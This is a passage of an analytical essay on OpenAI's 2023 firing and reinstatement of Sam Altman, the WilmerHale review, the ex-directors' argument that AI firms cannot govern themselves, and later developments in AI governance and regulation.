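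Toner explained the remark in her December interview with The Wall Street Journal. She said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal duties a director owes, if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic. Her answer, as The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* summarises it, was that under OpenAI's structure the charity's mission did not by definition require the for-profit business to survive. She also said that the directors had fired Altman to strengthen OpenAI.

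Toner has the stronger argument on the principle. A charity that could never let its business fail would in practice be working for the business. Sutskever accepted this, saying he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would be right. But he said the answer that weekend was "definitely" no, and he was probably right about that too. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no charity could have dismissed anyone. Toner's remark also gave Altman's supporters a sentence that sounded terrible to 770 people whose jobs and savings were at stake.

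### The settlement

By Tuesday the directors believed they had to undo the firing or let the company collapse. Altman had been demanding that the people who fired him resign. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed on a three-member board with Bret Taylor, who became chairman, and Lawrence Summers, an economist and former president of Harvard.

Altman made two concessions. He and Brockman stayed off the board, and he accepted an investigation of his conduct. The people negotiating his return had wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing, but the departing directors had insisted on the investigation and pressed for a new board independent enough to oversee it.

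During the negotiations, Altman texted Nadella to suggest a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. The final arrangement was nearly the same. Taylor and Summers, both suggested by Altman, therefore held two of the three seats, enough to decide any vote. This added to McCauley's worry about how long Taylor had known Altman. She said she knew less about Summers. Sutskever testified under oath that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation.

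### Rushed and unexplained?

People who helped the directors have said they handled the firing badly, as have Altman's friends. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters", a criticism that also applies to him. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors meant well and did not deserve hatred, but that firing Altman was a mistake and that they owed everyone affected a clear explanation.

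Toner testified that the directors gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to tell his side, did not pull their personnel files, and sought no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. "Rushed" is still an odd word for the decision, because the directors deliberated for more than a month. But they did so with very few people and prepared little for the aftermath.

They say they had to act in secret. Toner said, in remarks quoted by Silicon UK, that with any warning Altman "would pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could act. Sutskever had the same fear, and Altman's actions in the five days after he was fired make it look reasonable. The need for secrecy is a good answer to the complaint that the directors did not consult Microsoft or warn Altman. It is also a fair answer to the complaint that they interviewed so few people, since every interview could have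 leaked.

The need for surprise does less to justify firing Altman without a hearing, because the directors could have suspended him without warning and then listened to him before making the decision final. They did confront him on a call, but only after they had publicly announced his firing. People on the call remember him saying, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not recall the exchange.

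The need for surprise does not explain the directors' silence after noon on 17 November, because Altman knew by then that he had been fired. They had had weeks to write down two or three incidents they could prove, such as the false statement about the GPT-4 approvals, and to ask the executives who had complained for statements they would stand behind. Legal advice and a wish to protect their sources may explain some of the silence, but neither required the directors to announce the firing, days before a share sale, with only a single vague phrase of explanation.

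Toner said that employees backed Altman because they had heard that the company would otherwise be destroyed, and because they feared retaliation if they opposed him. Both fears are plausible. The signatures were not secret, and some people who hesitated got pleading calls from colleagues. These pressures are a good reason not to read the letter as a 97 percent vote of confidence in Altman's honesty. Toner's explanation works less well as a defence of the board's conduct, since employees heard only one account of their choices partly because the directors had not given them another.

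A better explanation might not have saved the decision. Murati knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, heard the directors' reasons again on Sunday night, and was still the first to sign the employees' letter. The share sale and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive to people who had read the memo. But the directors needed only enough staff to stay to keep the company running, and most of the 770 employees had not seen any of the evidence.

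## The argument that AI companies cannot govern themselves

Six months after leaving the board, the two directors turned their experience into a case for regulating the whole industry. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, stood by the decision to dismiss Altman and called on governments to step in. The Economist published the op-ed on 26 May. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

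1. If any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, because a charity with a public mission controlled the business.
2. OpenAI's attempt failed.
3. It failed because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and other AI companies face the same pressure.
4. Governments must therefore start building "effective regulatory frameworks now".

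They cited as evidence of the failure Altman's "long-standing patterns of behaviour", which they believed had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024) quotes the passage. They thought things had got worse since, pointing to Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff. Jan Leike, who had just left as co-leader of the team working on the long-term risks of AI, said safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025).

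Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes Toner and McCauley as saying that internal safeguards like OpenAI's "will not suffice", "even with every advantage". They also warned that badly designed laws could burden small companies and hold back "competition and innovation", according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024). They wanted policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies and to watch for loopholes, rules that protect early movers from competition, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it supervises. Business Insider pointed to a federal advisory board on AI safety, set up in April 2024, whose 22 members included Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Alphabet.

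That warning shows a problem with their argument. If money could defeat a charity's board, it can also influence a legislature. Governments do have an advantage over OpenAI's board, though. OpenAI's staff helped reverse Altman's firing by threatening to leave for Microsoft, but a company's staff can't overturn a law that way.

Within a week of Altman's return, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had already reached the same conclusion in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*. Tallarita (2024) warned policymakers in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* that relying on companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake. Toner and McCauley could add what they had seen as directors, which gave OpenAI's new board more reason to answer them.

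### Taylor and Summers reply

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers responded in The Economist on 30 May, writing that they did "not accept the claims" about events at OpenAI. They said their first step as directors had been to commission an outside review, and that Toner and McCauley had both given "ample input". According to Taylor and Summers, the reviewers rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined.

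They also said that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", according to Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. They repeated the defence that ChatGPT had begun as a research project. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) adds that they cited a new safety committee and OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House.

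Taylor and Summers's testimony about Altman has some value, but the old directors complained about what he told them before November 2023, and Taylor and Summers described a later six-month period. Lawyers were investigating Altman for about half of that period, and he had strong reason to be forthcoming.

In May 2024 the two sides agreed on regulation, at least in general terms. Taylor and Summers wrote that "accountability to government and government regulation is essential" (quoted in *Governance must keep pace with innovation*). Toner's own paper on costly signals suggests that this endorsement deserves little weight, because a company gives up nothing by endorsing regulation in the abstract. Three months later OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety testing of large models, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. That position was respectable,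 but it made the earlier agreement look weaker.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers based most of their argument on the WilmerHale review. OpenAI (2023) announced that December that the two had formed the committee overseeing the review and had chosen the law firm. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about 800 words.

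According to the summary, WilmerHale found "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about "product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It faulted them for moving quickly and for not warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that the board had acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

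Very little of this contradicts Toner and McCauley. The board had said in November 2023 that Altman was not candid with it, and WilmerHale concluded that this statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The apparent conflict is over safety, but if Altman told the directors that a safety panel had approved something when it hadn't, they had a reason to distrust him whether or not the product was dangerous. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus accused Taylor and Summers of rebutting a claim nobody had made, and noted that they never used the word "candor". He overstates this a little, because Toner and McCauley had brought up "internal safety protocols" themselves, and a reader could easily have thought the dispute was about safety.

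The summary also supports less than either side claims. It states that the directors accurately described their reasons, but it does not establish that those reasons were true. Its phrase "did not mandate removal" means that the board did not have to fire Altman. The dispute is over whether the board was right to fire him, and boards dismiss chief executives for much less than conduct that requires removal. The summary gives no finding on whether Altman misled the directors.

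Taylor and Altman were both more conciliatory in March 2024 than the later exchange suggests. Taylor told reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors*, 2024). Altman apologised for a dispute with a former director, saying he could have handled it "with more grace and care" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*).

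Toner and McCauley complained in the op-ed that OpenAI had not shared the report with its staff or the public. People involved in the review told journalists in 2026 that WilmerHale never wrote a report and instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally, partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Taylor said the briefings left "no need for a formal written report". An employee said the investigators who interviewed them were much more interested in the events of the firing than in Altman's longer record. Lawyers who worked on the review called it independent and comprehensive.

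OpenAI's summary is still decent evidence that the lawyers found no fraud, since a company that hid a fraud behind such a summary would run a serious legal risk. But it can't establish who told whom what. When Taylor and Summers cited the findings against the former directors, they were relying on a summary that their own committee had released, and outsiders couldn't check it against a longer account.

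### Profit, Altman or the board?

The third step in the op-ed's argument, that profit incentives are to blame, needs the most scrutiny. The nonprofit board failed both to get reliable information from its chief executive and to keep him from returning after it fired him.

The pursuit of profit explains the second failure well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, borrows the idea of "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They argued that public companies shed their social commitments because directors fear a takeover by someone who would put profit first, and believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value. OpenAI had guarded against this by insulating its board from shareholders. But it had also given its employees and Microsoft large stakes in future profits, and it could not operate without them. The chapter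 calls such people and firms "superstakeholders". They can shut a company down by leaving, which gives them more power than ordinary shareholders, who can sell or sue.

The chapter is openly speculative about what happened inside OpenAI, but its theory closely fits the share sale and Microsoft's job offers. The theory also applies to other companies, because any AI start-up needs scarce engineers and enormous computing power, and few can pay for them entirely in cash. The chapter discusses tying employees' shares to safety targets, but notes that someone would have to measure safety, and that shares vesting in three years would do little to discourage a risk that might appear in ten.

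Profit explains the first failure less well. Altman held no direct equity in OpenAI. If he earned nothing from the Startup Fund, as OpenAI says, he had no obvious commercial reason to keep quiet about owning it. He also had no obvious commercial reason to misreport McCauley's opinion of Toner. A different chief executive under the same pressure might have been open with the board.

The complaints about safety fit the argument better. After GPT-4's release in 2023, Leike emailed board members, "We are prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". That summer OpenAI promised his team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it later said it had received 1 to 2 percent, which OpenAI disputes.

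The board's own weaknesses also undercut the op-ed's first premise, that OpenAI attempted self-governance "with every advantage". In 2023 the company had an unusually strong legal structure but a fairly weak board. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, noted that the board had limited experience, seemed unable to replace three departed members, and lacked senior corporate figures who could manage the relationship with Microsoft. Sue Yoon, a former director, called them "a bunch of J.V. people", meaning a school's second team. The new board seems to have agreed that there was room for improvement. In March 2024 it added three directors with experience of running large organisations, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

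One way to weigh the three causes is to imagine changing them one at a time. If the chief executive had been more candid, the crisis of November 2023 would probably not have happened, but the board would still have struggled to impose a decision that cost the staff a great deal of money, such as holding back a profitable model for a year. A more experienced board might have won by hearing Altman's side first and publishing what it could prove. Without the share sale and Microsoft's offer, many employees would still have been loyal to Altman, but far fewer could have afforded to act on that loyalty. Profit strongly influenced the outcome of the crisis, though it probably didn't cause it.

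The conflict also made it harder for the next board to be independent. A writer in City Journal, who thought the firing "remarkably naïve", cites Hagey's observation that investors were not going to fund a company that could self-destruct so easily. If that is right, a board that uses its power gives investors a reason to demand that it lose that power.

One company's failure can show that self-governance isn't "reliable", to use Toner and McCauley's word, but not that it never works. Reliability is a reasonable thing to ask for when a few companies are building something that might be very dangerous. The headline's "mustn't" goes further than the evidence. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) saw both promise and limits in OpenAI's structure and asked how the government might encourage nonprofit forms. Rozenshtein had co-written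 the "death knell" article less than a year earlier.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried a different design. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the right to elect a majority of the directors without asking the existing ones. At OpenAI the directors chose their own successors, so a deadlocked board could not add members to break the deadlock.

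*Amoral Drift* raises several doubts about the trust. Trustees serve only one-year terms, and by early 2025 two of the original five had left without being replaced. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company and its larger stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms, but stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe and profitable. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust still elects most of the board, while a company held by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

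Anthropic's trust makes it easier to appoint an independent board, but it does less to help that board prevail against opposition. Directors who dismissed the chief executive would face employees with valuable shares and two investors, Amazon and Google, that also supply the company's computing power. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position when they fired Altman.

### What the two have argued since

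Toner had begun setting out what regulation should look like before the op-ed appeared. In an April 2024 TED talk, she said companies should have to disclose what they are building, what it can do and how they manage the risks. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies* reports that she also wanted better data on AI failures and outside auditors with the right to examine companies' work. The policy half of her TED AI Show interview that May, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), covered the gaps in knowledge and conflicting interests between AI developers and lawmakers.

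Toner proposed a longer list of measures to a Senate judiciary subcommittee in September 2024. It included transparency requirements for high-stakes AI, research on how to measure AI systems, a market of independent auditors, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. She told the senators that the leading companies treat building AGI as a serious goal, and that the public had not grasped this.

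These proposals are modest for someone who thinks self-governance has failed. None would let an official forbid a model. Most would give outsiders information that doesn't pass through the chief executive, which Toner had lacked as a director. They do less about her other problem, which was that people with money at stake could overturn her decisions.

In 2025 Toner turned to how society copes with AI that is already spreading. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview, is partly about "adaptation buffers", her term for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when almost anyone can get it. She wants governments to use that time to prepare defences, since she doubts they can stop the spread for long. McCauley has said much less in public. Her main statement after the op-ed is her deposition, which was about the firing and the board and hardly mentioned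 policy.

### OpenAI and Washington after the op-ed

Toner and McCauley wrote that events since Altman's return "bode ill" for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance. The restructuring that followed only partly supports their view. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the charity would hold a "significant" stake. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped its plan to end the charity's control. It completed the restructuring that October. Investors' returns are no longer capped. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of the company and appoints its directors.

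The charity kept its formal control, which the op-ed's readers might not have expected. But all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, so it is hard to see how one board would check the other. State officials helped to preserve that control when OpenAI was ready to give it up, which supports Toner and McCauley's view that a company's promises need an outside enforcer.

The dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is harder to interpret. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory groups that they had followed the company's norms at the time. They denied leaking to the press and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI replied that an investigation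 had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which amounts to denying that it retaliated against them for raising safety concerns.

Both accounts could be partly right if the rules were stricter on paper than in practice. The researchers themselves wrote that policies for one sensitive investigation were "being developed in real time". In the letter, they urged OpenAI to honour a commitment Altman had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They had to ask because the access depended on his word, and that matters more to the op-ed's argument than who was at fault. Two years earlier, Toner had proposed making outside audits a legal requirement.

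The US government has become far more involved since 2024. An October 2026 Lawfare article describes how what it calls a "de facto" licensing system developed. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

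Officials had shown that they could enforce a decision against a leading AI company, which the OpenAI board had been unable to do. But Toner and McCauley had asked for a different kind of regulation. The framework is nominally voluntary, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The op-ed's other warning applies to proposals that would give federal oversight a firmer basis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises one that would displace state laws before the federal rules were ready. That proposal would also have a government testing centre work out how to measure dangerous capabilities together with the companies it was testing. The centre's officials would depend on the companies for much of what they knew, as OpenAI's outside directors had depended on Altman.
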